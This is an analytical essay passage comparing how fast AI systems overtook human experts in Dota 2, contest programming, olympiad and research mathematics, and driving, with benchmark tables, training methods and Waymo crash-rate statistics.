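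OpenAI Five went from below human to above human performance in its restricted version of Dota 2, if the standard is beating the best players the first time they face it. A second run, called Rerun, supports this. OpenAI trained it from scratch on the final version of the game, and after two months it was winning over 98% of games against the program that had beaten OG. That corresponds to a lead of about 680 Elo points, though this may be exaggerated because the two programs were so similar. Two months is therefore a fair upper estimate of the training time for a team that had already spent ten months finding out what worked.

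OpenAI had not shown that the method would work in the full game of Dota, with all 117 heroes, and the extra training might have been very expensive. When OpenAI added even one new kind of action, the program sometimes tried it, did badly and never used it again.

Neither program had clearly reached a limit when its project stopped. AlphaStar's main agents improved steadily throughout the 44 days. OpenAI switched off Five the day after the public games. It ended Rerun once that run had confirmed the earlier result, although Berner and colleagues believed Rerun would have kept improving.

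## Competition programming and mathematics

A computer can determine the result of a programming contest, as it can for a game of Dota 2. Contestants write programs to solve set problems, and an automatic judge runs them on hidden tests. Computers can also check many mathematical answers, and even whole proofs if the author writes them in a suitable language.

In 2022 the best AI system performed about as well as the average contestant in programming competitions. In September 2025 an OpenAI system solved more problems at the leading university programming contest than any human team. In 2026 AI systems began to settle mathematical questions that had been open for decades. Most of these systems are language models, which are neural networks that first learn to predict the next word in a huge body of text.

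### From average contestant to first place

Codeforces is a website that holds regular programming contests and rates its users with a system much like Elo. DeepMind tested its program AlphaCode on Codeforces problems in 2022. DeepMind had trained AlphaCode on 715 gigabytes of public code and then on contest problems. For each new problem, AlphaCode wrote a huge number of programs, discarded those that failed the examples in the problem statement, and submitted at most ten of the rest.

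*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) reports that in ten simulated contests an average of 54.3% of contestants did better than AlphaCode. Yet *Programming Is Hard* (2022) gives its estimated rating as 1238, which put it in the top 28% of users who had recently competed. The two figures use different comparison groups. The 28% figure counts each recent user once, but stronger users probably enter more contests and so make up a larger share of the contestants in any one contest.

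| Date | System | Rating or result | Compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | AlphaCode | 1238 (estimate) | Top 28% of recent users |
| December 2023 | AlphaCode 2 | No rating published | Better than about 85% of contestants (estimate) |
| September 2024 | o1 | 1673 | 89th percentile |
| December 2024 | o3 | 2724 | 99.8th percentile |
| September 2025 | OpenAI's system at the university finals | 12 of 12 problems | Best human team solved 11 |

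OpenAI's o1 and o3 are reasoning models, which write out a long series of intermediate steps before they answer. GPT-4o, a general language model that OpenAI released in May 2024, had a rating of 808, well below AlphaCode's. Seven months later, o3's rating was almost 2,000 points higher.

A percentile can make a system look closer to the top than it is. The best human ratings on Codeforces were close to 4000, so o3 was more than 1,200 points behind the leaders. It should have outperformed a given leader about once in a thousand contests, by the Elo formula.

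Part of the improvement came from replacing human design with training. OpenAI entered a version of o1, called o1-ioi, in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school pupils. According to *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), o1-ioi generated 10,000 solutions for each part of a problem and used a complicated human-designed strategy to choose which to submit. OpenAI later tried o3 on the same problems. With 1,000 solutions per problem and a much simpler selection method, o3 still passed the gold-medal threshold within the contest's limit of 50 submissions. It had learned to test its own programs, which was part of what the human-designed strategy did for o1-ioi.

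In the summer of 2025, a few people still outperformed OpenAI's systems in programming contests. In July, Przemysław Dębiak won a ten-hour contest in Tokyo, with an OpenAI model in second place. In August, OpenAI's system did better than all but five of the 330 contestants at that year's Olympiad in Informatics.

At the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) finals in Baku on 4 September, 139 university teams had five hours to solve 12 problems, and only fully correct programs earned points (Google DeepMind, 2025). Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10. The best human team, from St Petersburg State University, solved 11. OpenAI's system solved all 12 under the same time limit, with the official judge testing its programs (The Decoder, *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*). *Google and OpenAI Models Outperform Humans at ICPC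 Coding Finals* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 11 of the problems and an experimental model solved the hardest one.

The margin was therefore one problem in one contest, which is weak evidence. The comparison also depends on resources. Three students share one computer at the ICPC, whereas an AI system can work on every problem at once, and OpenAI did not publish how much computing power it used. But no human team has ever solved all 12 problems in a final, and 12 is the maximum score, so the result may understate the system's lead. September 2025 is a reasonable date for when AI passed the best human teams in this kind of contest, about three and a half years after AlphaCode reached the middle of the human range.

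### Reinforcement learning with checkable answers

OpenAI has not published the details of how it trained its reasoning models, but the general method is well known. It rewards a model for answers that a computer can check:

1. The model begins as a language model that has already learned from a large body of text, including mathematics and code.
2. It makes several attempts at the same problem. Each is a written chain of reasoning that ends in an answer or a program, and some randomness in the choice of words makes the attempts differ.
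3. A checker gives each attempt a reward *r*. A program might get 1 if it passes every test and 0 if it fails any. For a mathematical problem, the checker can compare the final answer with a stored one.
4. Training makes the words in attempts with an above-average reward more likely and the words in the others less likely.
5. The changed model moves on to other problems and repeats the process.

In a simple version, the size and direction of the change for one attempt depend on its advantage:

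A = r − average r

Suppose two of eight attempts are correct. The average reward is 0.25, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and each failed one has an advantage of −0.25. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

The model must therefore solve a problem occasionally before it can learn to solve it reliably. If it succeeds 1% of the time, 64 attempts have a 47% chance of including at least one success. If it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, that chance is 0.6%. A network with random settings would practically never write a working program, so the method starts with a language model. AlphaZero could start from random moves because even a game between two very weak players can have a winner.

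Unlike imitation, this training doesn't require an expert's solution, only a test of whether the model's own solution works, so the model's ability isn't limited to that of the people who wrote its training text. But the test checks only the result. A model can reach the right number through faulty reasoning, or write a program that passes the tests but fails on a case they leave out.

### How AlphaProof learns from proofs

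Checking every step of a proof removes that weakness. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Its kernel, a small core program, accepts a proof only if each step follows from the ones before. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that learned to write such proofs.

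A proof in Lean resembles a game for one player, with the current goal as the position on the board and each step as a move. To prove that the sum of two even numbers, *a* = 2*m* and *b* = 2*n*, is even, the player must find a whole number *k* for which *a* + *b* = 2*k*. Proposing *k* = *m* + *n* changes the goal to 2*m* + 2*n* = 2(*m* + *n*), which one step of routine algebra completes. Proposing *k* = *m* + 2*n* leaves a goal that cannot be proved because it is false unless *n* = 0.

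AlphaProof adapts AlphaZero's method to this game:

1. A system based on Google's Gemini model translates about 1 million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements.
2. AlphaProof tries to prove or disprove the statements. A neural network proposes the next step, and a search tries out different lines.
3. When the kernel accepts a proof, training makes the network more likely to propose the steps in it.
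4. The improved network can then prove harder statements, which provide new material for training.
5. Faced with an especially hard problem, AlphaProof generates many variants of it and trains on those before it returns to the original.

A mistranslated problem usually does little harm in training, because it is still a mathematical statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove. The large number of statements and the variants replace self-play, which gave AlphaZero challenges that became harder as it improved.

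### Three Olympiads

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a contest for school pupils. It has six problems worth seven points each, and contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours each.

| Year | System | Points out of 42 | Who vouched for the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | 28 | Mathematicians whom DeepMind asked to grade it |
| 2025 | Gemini Deep Think | 35 | Official IMO graders |
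| 2025 | Experimental OpenAI model | 35 | Former medallists who graded it for OpenAI |
| 2026 | Huawei's model | 42 | Huawei |
| 2026 | Xiaohongshu's model | 42 | Xiaohongshu |

According to Google DeepMind (2024), AlphaProof and a separate geometry program together solved four problems in 2024, earning a silver-medal score one point short of gold. The conditions were easier than the contestants'. People translated the problems into Lean by hand, and the system took up to three days on some problems, though it solved one within minutes.

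The programmer Simon Willison considered the following year's result much more impressive, because a single Google model read the problems in ordinary language and finished within the official time. Dawn (2025) quotes the president of the IMO confirming Google's 35 points. OpenAI's model also solved five of the six problems, but the company announced that score itself. Five human contestants earned full marks.

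The Express Tribune's *Google, OpenAI earn gold at high school maths contest* (2025) reports that both companies used general-purpose reasoning models. AlphaProof had needed a formal language and a system built for mathematics, but within a year more general models that wrote their proofs in ordinary language did better.

In July 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest* (2026) attributes both scores to the companies' own statements. Xiaohongshu's statement mentions the IMO's official judging process, which implies that official graders marked its answers. According to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*, seven of the 666 human contestants also had full marks.

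If the companies' claims are correct, AI systems went from silver level to the maximum score in two years. A system with a perfect score has equalled the best contestants, but the contest cannot show whether it has surpassed them because nobody can score higher. The contestants are also still at school, so researchers need harder problems to compare AI with professional mathematicians.

### FrontierMath

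Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, commissioned the problems in its FrontierMath test from mathematicians. The hardest part of the test, Tier 4, originally had 50 problems. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest take days. Every problem has a definite answer, often a whole number, so a program can check it. The test does not require a proof.

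Wolf (2025), in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, reported a best score of 6.3% that July, which is three of the 48 problems that Epoch kept private. Fourteen months later the best score was 97.6%, on a corrected set of problems:

| Date | Model | Tier 4 score | Problem set |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | o4-mini | 6.3% | Original |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 19% | Original |
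| Early 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | Original |
| Mid-2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | Corrected |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | Corrected |

The scores for the last two models come from *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of that model. Astra's score is equivalent to solving 40 of the 41 problems that remained private.

The correction probably accounts for part of the rise. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the Tier 4 problems and removed seven (*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, 2026). If a model could not score on any of those 19, the highest possible score on the original set was 62%, and GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% would correspond to about 61% of the sound problems. Errors could then explain up to half of the difference between GPT-5.4 Pro's score and GPT-5.6 Sol's. But the same adjustment raises the July 2025 score only to about 10%, so most of the improvement since then must be real.

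OpenAI paid for FrontierMath's development and had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4, along with their solutions. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 problems and 55% of the other 20. An unfair advantage should have produced the opposite pattern, though with so few problems the difference could be due to chance.

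It is hard to say when the models passed the best human, because the problems cover most branches of modern mathematics and few mathematicians could solve many outside their own branch. A model could beat any one person at Tier 4 as a whole and still be worse than a specialist at each problem. Astra's score is high enough that this distinction hardly matters for problems with known answers, but most research is on problems without them.

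### Open problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, posed many hundreds of problems. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester lists them on a website, which has become an informal test of AI. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive wrongly claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. The model had found solutions that were already in the literature (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

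Real solutions followed within months, although most attempts failed. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reported in early 2026 that AI systems succeeded on only 1–2% of the problems people tried, mostly the easier ones. In May an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Fields medalist Tim Gowers called the result a milestone. An Ars Technica article reposted on SoylentNews (2026) noted that the proof combined existing ideas from several fields and introduced no new technique.

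Single successes do not show how often a system fails. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) cites the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that companies announce successes but not failures, costs or human help. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore fixed the problems and the budget in advance. Bloom chose 68 conjectures, all open in August 2026, that he considered especially difficult and interesting. Each model had one attempt at each conjecture, with $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time, and had to produce a proof or disproof that Lean accepted.

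Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved two problems and the other four models solved none. Astra disproved one conjecture in 15 hours for $218 and proved another in 16 hours for $247. Epoch then made further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups, which raised the total to five. The attempts cost over $220,000 in total, and 172 attempts at the remaining problems produced no solutions. When Astra could solve a problem, it often did so repeatedly, succeeding in all six attempts at one and all four at another.

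Requiring a Lean proof makes the test harder than ordinary research. OpenAI's written proof about unit distances was 18 pages, but its Lean version was 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result that the paper could cite. A model might find a correct argument but run out of money while formalising it.

The scores of 3% and 97.6% can't be compared directly because the two tests measure AI against different things. On a list of open problems, the entire mathematical community scores zero when the test begins. A lone mathematician given 72 hours for each of Bloom's 68 conjectures would probably solve none. A model that solves two could therefore be far above any individual at this kind of work, but the result doesn't show that it could replace the community, which Hall's full sense of hyperhuman would require.

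In October 2026 OpenAI published papers by an unreleased model on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and claimed to have fully solved 63% of the 372, or about 6% of those it tried. The model used an average of about three hours of computing per result. One of the papers proves that the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which determine how regularly prime numbers are spaced, never have a real part above 7/8. The Riemann hypothesis holds that the relevant zeros all have a real part of exactly 1/2, and nobody had previously excluded a strip of any fixed width.

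Of the 372 results, 42% came with a complete Lean proof, including the one about the zeta function. Lean can certify that these proofs are valid, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. Within four days of publication, OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics.

By 29 October, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures, many of them in OpenAI's October release. A specialist had chosen the conjectures for their difficulty, yet a quarter of them were solved in about two months. The total of 17 can't be compared directly with Astra's two, because it isn't the score of a single model under Epoch's budget.

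Research also involves choosing questions and developing ideas that other people can use, and the evidence on AI's ability to do this is more mixed. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem* reports that when GPT-5.4 Pro solved another Erdős problem in about 80 minutes, Tao said the proof revealed a connection whose value went well beyond the problem. In the second round of the First Proof project, 30 referees judged AI solutions to ten unpublished problems from mathematicians' own research, and seven of the problems received at least one passing solution. Epoch AI's *AI in math* finds that 25% of mathematical preprints acknowledged the use of AI in August 2026, but only 6% credited it with a substantial research contribution.

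### Contest programs and working software

Programming contests, too, leave out parts of the job. A contest problem comes with a complete description and tests that settle whether the answer is right. Working programmers often have to change a large body of existing code following vague instructions, and their colleagues have to be able to maintain the result.

OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra suggest a gap between mathematics and software. The model scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, but 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, and 53.3% on the main part of FrontierCode, which tests for clean code that a project could accept. Epoch also found that Astra set a record on its combined index of mathematical ability but trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on its index of software engineering.

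OpenAI lists no human scores for these coding tests, so a result of 53.3% could be above or below what a good engineer would achieve. The percentages do not prove that human engineers are better, because test designers deliberately choose tasks that current models fail and replace a test when the scores get too high.

Reports from practical use are more favourable. The technical publication Latent Space, which had early access, called Astra one of a new class of models that are "fully capable AI Engineers in their own right". Its testers tried the model on every practical task they could think of, including choosing and training other models, but they did not give the same tasks to human engineers under comparable conditions. The evidence that AI has passed human experts is therefore much stronger for contest programming than for software work.

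### Did these systems learn a single domain?

AlphaCode trained on code and AlphaProof on formal mathematics, so each learned one domain. Neither passed the best humans. AlphaCode performed at the level of an average contestant, and AlphaProof needed a second program and up to three days per problem to reach silver-medal level. Their developers moved on to other systems, so it is unclear whether either had reached a limit.

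The systems that went further were general language models with additional training on problems whose answers can be checked. Their training time is hard to define because they already had broad knowledge of mathematics and programming when that training began. It could be measured from the start of the additional training or from the start of training on text, when the network was still random, and the companies have published neither figure.

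Method time is easier to estimate. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and won the ICPC comparison a year later. The claimed perfect scores in olympiad mathematics came less than two years after o1. These counts leave out the years spent developing language models.

A general learner can also reach expert level in several domains at about the same time. Google used versions of Gemini Deep Think at the mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 and at the ICPC in September, and aggregoctt's *Gemini AI solves coding problem that stumped 139 human teams* reports Google's statement that it did not train a new model for the ICPC. People built separate learners for draughts and backgammon but did not have to for these two contests.

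But the models did not improve evenly across domains. On Epoch's indexes, Astra is ahead in mathematics and Claude Fable 5.1 is ahead in software, so a model's training still affects which domains it is best at. Olympiad mathematics and contest programming both have many problems and quick, reliable ways to check answers. The cases from 2024 to 2026 in which models quickly passed human experts are best documented in domains with both features.

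## Driving

A system learning to drive has no stock of ready-made problems and no quick way to check its answers. It gathers experience only as fast as the car can drive, and a bad mistake can kill someone. A neural network was steering a van in the late 1980s, but it took until the 2020s for driverless taxis to crash less often than the average driver on the same streets. Nobody has yet shown that they drive better than the best humans.

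### From ALVINN to driverless taxis

*ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1988) described a neural network at Carnegie Mellon University that took images from a camera and a laser range finder and produced a steering direction. After training on simulated road images, the network steered a test vehicle along real roads. *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (Pomerleau, 1990) reported that the network could learn to steer in under five minutes by watching a person drive.

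ALVINN learned by imitating a good driver, who stays in the middle of the lane, so its examples never showed how to get back there from the edge. Pomerleau therefore shifted the pictures sideways, as if the van were badly placed, and paired them with the steering needed to recover. ALVINN later drove at 55 mph on highways in light traffic, according to *15.3.25 CMU Road Followers, ALVINN YARF MANIAC* in the bibliography VisionBib. But it had learned only to follow a road, which is a small part of driving.

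DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, later held three contests for driverless vehicles:

| Date | Course | Finalists | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2004 | Desert, about 140 miles | 15 | None finished; the best covered 7.3 miles |
| October 2005 | Desert, 132 miles | 23 | Five finished, the fastest in 6 hours 53 minutes |
| November 2007 | Mock city, about 55 miles | 11 | Six finished |

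In 2005, all but one of the finalists got further than the best vehicle of 2004. The 2007 course was harder in a different way because, according to DARPA, the vehicles had to merge, park and cross intersections among cars with human drivers.

This progress encouraged bold forecasts. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people could use the company's self-driving cars within five years. In 2016 Ford promised to have a car without a steering wheel in ride-hailing services by 2021. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road by the following year.

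Google's self-driving project, by then a company called Waymo, opened a driverless service to the public in 2020, about three years later than Brin had predicted and only in part of Phoenix. Ford gave up on its self-driving partner Argo AI in 2022. Tesla started a small robotaxi service in Austin in 2025, with an employee in each car. Hall's expectation of cheap AI drivers in the 2020s was closer than Brin's, Ford's or Tesla's.

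Waymo's service had reached 14 cities by September 2026 (Compton 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Hubbard reports that Waymo gave about 357,000 driverless rides a week in California that month (2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

### Crashes per million miles

Researchers compare driverless cars with people by counting crashed vehicles per million miles. Waymo calculates its human benchmark roughly as follows:

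1. It takes police records of crashes, and estimates of miles driven, for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates. It leaves out freeways.
2. It counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes, because a collision between two human drivers involves two vehicles from the human population. In 2022 the US had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles.
3. It raises the number of injury crashes to allow for the 32% or so that nobody reports to the police.
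4. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since dense areas have more crashes.

The latest peer-reviewed comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), comes from Waymo's researchers and covers 56.7 million driverless miles. Waymo's cars had injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections 96% less often than human drivers did, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 87% to 99%. None of the eleven crash types was significantly more frequent for Waymo's cars than for human drivers.

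Waymo has since applied the same method to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026:

| Waymo vehicles in crashes with | Expected at the human rate | Actual | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| *Injury crashes by type:* | | | | |
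| Vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94–98% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |
| One vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |

The counts in the first three rows are calculated from Waymo's published reductions. The intervals are based on the number of Waymo crashes and calculated as if the human rate were known exactly, so they are slightly too narrow. They also leave out any error in the adjustment for unreported injuries. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

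Almost half of Waymo's injury crashes are rear-end collisions, and in most of these the other driver probably hit the Waymo. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examined the more severe rear-end crashes of driverless cars from several companies. The driverless car was hit from behind about eight times as often as it hit the vehicle in front. For human drivers, the two are equally common.

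### An independent check

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, made its own comparison of Waymo's driverless cars and human drivers for 2021 to 2024. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the crash reports and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers. Waymo's rate of hitting another vehicle from behind was 91% lower, and its rate of being hit from behind was 40% lower.

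The IIHS summary *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives the underlying count as 64 crashes in about 50 million miles. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be from about 59% to 75%. The result varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

The San Francisco results are more puzzling, because Teoh and colleagues found 35% fewer crashes there, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. Driverless cars may be better at avoiding injuries than minor crashes. But Waymo's human benchmark for San Francisco is also very high, at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles compared with 2.49 in Los Angeles, so the size of the reduction depends heavily on how well Waymo has weighted the city's streets.

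### Why deaths are harder to compare

If crashes of some kind happen at a rate *r* per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is

P = e^(−rn)

To show with 95% confidence that a car crashes less often than human drivers, a test must cover enough distance without a crash that a driver with the human crash rate would have at most a 5% chance of doing the same. The minimum distance is n = 2.996 / r, where r is the human crash rate per unit of distance. This is about three times the average distance between human crashes.

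| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Miles needed without one | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million | 13 days |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million | 8 months |
| Death | 0.0109 | 275 million | 12½ years |

The last column assumes that the cars drive day and night at 25 mph. The first two rates are Waymo's benchmarks. The death rate is a national figure from *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation study by Kalra and Paddock. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives the same 275 million miles. When RAND published the study, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles, according to Fortune (2016).

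A single death during the test raises the required distance to about 435 million miles. Measuring a death rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Waymo drives more than 4 million miles a week, so it would need about 40 years to cover that distance. It says it does not yet have enough miles to compare deaths separately.

CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes Waymo as saying that its cars had no serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, where a typical driver would have had about 1.2 over the same distance. This is weak evidence that the cars are safer, because a typical driver would also have had none about 30% of the time.

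### Objections and replies

Waymo measures its own safety, but Teoh and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from the crash reports that US regulators require companies to file. Even if they had missed one reportable crash for every one they counted, Waymo's crash rate would still have been 36% lower than the human rate. But they relied on mileage that Waymo provides voluntarily. Other companies do not publish theirs, so nobody can say whether their cars are also safer than people.

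The companies also write their own crash descriptions. Jang used a language model to classify these descriptions. Of 26 crashes in which the recorded damage showed that the driverless car had hit the other vehicle, the model classified only seven that way. Of 241 crashes with a recorded injury, 18 had descriptions that mentioned nothing that would make the crash reportable. Waymo's own comparison is less affected because it mostly uses the separate entries for injuries and airbags.

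Waymo's cars are often empty, which leaves fewer people to injure in a crash. Jang estimates that this explains about 42% of the apparent difference in how often crashes cause an injury. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes have fallen about as much as injury crashes. This is a good answer, since the airbag benchmark also isn't adjusted for unreported crashes.

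The comparison covers only the places where Waymo operates. Matching the human drivers to the same counties makes it fair for those streets, though Waymo cannot yet adjust for the time of day. The comparison provides no evidence about freeways or snow. A person who learned to drive in Phoenix can drive, perhaps badly, in Minnesota in January, but IIHS notes that no vehicle can yet drive itself under all conditions.

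In unclear situations, a Waymo car can request information from a human agent. Waymo says an outside audit found that this practice is consistent with industry standards and that the cars are truly autonomous, which addresses the suspicion that people secretly drive them remotely. But the crash figures cover the cars and staff working together, so they don't show how safe the cars would be without help.

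The most important objection to the claim that driverless cars have passed human experts is that the benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) argues that beating it is not much of an achievement. In *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, GHSA, the association of US state highway safety offices, complains that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while accepting human drivers' record.

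Waymo wants to compare its crash rate with that of sober, attentive drivers, but nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover. It has instead compared its insurance claims with those for newer cars, which have better safety equipment. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than newer cars and 92% fewer than cars in general. Better equipment is therefore unlikely to explain the difference, but the comparison does not separate good drivers from bad ones.

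Finding the best human driver may be impossible. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year for 50 years covers 600,000 miles and, at the benchmark rate, would average about 2.3 injury crashes. One in ten such drivers would have none by luck alone, compared with two in three at Waymo's rate. A lifetime contains too few crashes to rank individual drivers, so driving has no counterpart to Carlsen's Elo rating.

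### How much of the driver is learned

ALVINN learned to steer, while people or conventional programs did everything else. In 2005 Stanley, the Stanford car that won the desert race, used its lasers to learn what safe ground looked like and its camera to find more of it further ahead. Programmers wrote most of its other software by hand. The teams of 2007 also relied largely on handwritten rules to decide which car goes first at an intersection.

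Self-driving systems have since come to rely much more on neural networks. Waymo uses them to recognise objects, predict what other road users will do and propose a path. Its engineers still supply detailed maps and a separate check on the proposed path. Tesla went further, saying in 2024 that a single network had replaced more than 300,000 lines of handwritten code for driving on city streets. That version still required a person to watch the road and be ready to take over.

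Driving is a weaker test of the claim than Go. For most of the history of self-driving cars, people wrote the code that determined what the car did, and no company has published a measure of how much of its system is learned.

### Experience at the speed of traffic

An earlier Waymo study, which Jang summarises, found 80% fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles, which put the cars ahead of the average driver by about 2023. That was 16 years after the Urban Challenge and about 35 years after ALVINN. If the standard is the best human driver, as in the other domains, the method time for learned driving is at least 38 years and still growing.

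One reason is that driving on real roads can't be sped up. At 25 mph, Waymo's 271.3 million miles amount to about 1,200 years of non-stop driving, while OpenAI Five played the equivalent of at least 30,000 years within ten months. A system also learns little about danger from most of its driving, because at the human rate, a car driving day and night at 25 mph would be in an injury crash only about once every 15 months.

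Dangerous situations also come in many varieties. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds, and each occurs on average once in 10 million miles. A fleet meets one of them about every 10,000 miles, so its engineers always have problems to fix. Yet after 10 million miles it has still not met about 370 of the kinds, and it must drive about 69 million miles before the expected number of unmet kinds falls to one. A car can therefore drive well almost all the time for years before it is safe enough to drive without supervision.

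AlphaZero could lose millions of games without hurting anyone. In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a street in Tempe, Arizona, and Uber suspended its road tests for months. In 2023 a car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a woman 20 feet after a human driver had hit her. Cruise lost its permit to carry passengers without a driver in California, and General Motors stopped funding the service in 2024. To avoid such accidents, companies put people in the cars to intervene. This makes driving experience expensive to collect, and the system can't learn from what its mistakes would have caused.

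Simulation avoids the cost and the danger, but only if the simulated world behaves like the real one. A computer can reproduce the rules of Go exactly, but for driving it has to imitate things like rain on a camera lens and a cyclist who changes her mind. A system can also learn to exploit the simulator's errors.

*TeraSim (2025)* tested the planning part of Autoware Universe, a freely available driving system, in simulated traffic. The software was given the correct position of every object, so it could not fail by misreading a camera image. It still crashed about once every 240 miles, roughly 2,000 times as often as an average human driver. Either the software was very poor or the simulated traffic was more dangerous than real traffic, and finding out which would require tests on real roads.

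## Why some crossings are fast and others slow

AlphaZero passed every human chess player within an afternoon. Researchers have trained neural networks to drive since 1988, and nobody has yet shown that one drives better than the best human. The table below compares the domains from all seven cases. "Est." marks an estimate. A plus sign marks an unfinished count, either because machines still perform below the best human or because the developers stopped.

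| Domain | Field time | Method time | Training time | Source of feedback | Best human reliably passed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draughts | about 37 years (est.) | 7 years, from Chinook's start (est.) | None; people tuned Chinook by hand | Search and endgame databases | Yes, 1996 |
| Backgammon | Unknown | about 10 years (est.) | Unknown | Results of self-play | Probably, about 2000 |
| Chess | 49 years | about 22 years for learning programs | Under 4 hours | Results of self-play | Yes, by search in 2006 and by a learner in 2017 |
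| Go | At least 30 years | 9 to 23 years | about 36 hours (est.) | Results of self-play | Yes in normal play, 2017; later programs fall into known traps |
| ImageNet photographs | 3 to 8 years for part of the range | 17 to 22 years (est.) | Unknown | Human labels | Not clearly |
| Diabetic retinopathy | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Human grades | No; the average doctor in some tests |
| StarCraft II | 21+ years (est.) | Unknown | 44+ days | Human games, then results | No |
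| Dota 2, restricted | Unknown | about 10 months (est.) | At most 2 months (est.) | Results of self-play, plus rewards set by people | Yes, if the humans are meeting it for the first time |
| Programming contests | about 3½ years from the middle of the range | about 1 year | Unknown | Human text, then automatic tests | Narrowly, in one final, 2025 |
| Olympiad mathematics | Unknown | Under 2 years | Unknown | Human text, then checked answers | Level with the best pupils, according to the companies |
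| Driving | Unknown | 38+ years | None | Human driving, simulation, real traffic | No; only the average driver |

Only chess, Go and the restricted version of Dota 2 have a training time for a system that ended up better than the best human. A computer can run all three games by itself as often as its owners like, so the best-known evidence for fast crossings comes from one kind of domain.

### How wide is the human range?

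In *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky described a diagram he often drew in lectures. It shows a mouse, a chimpanzee, the "village idiot" and Einstein near the left end of an intelligence scale that continues far to the right. Yudkowsky thought Einstein's brain differed from the village idiot's by "engine tweaks" at most. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram in 2006 and told him that Einstein should be "way off on the right".

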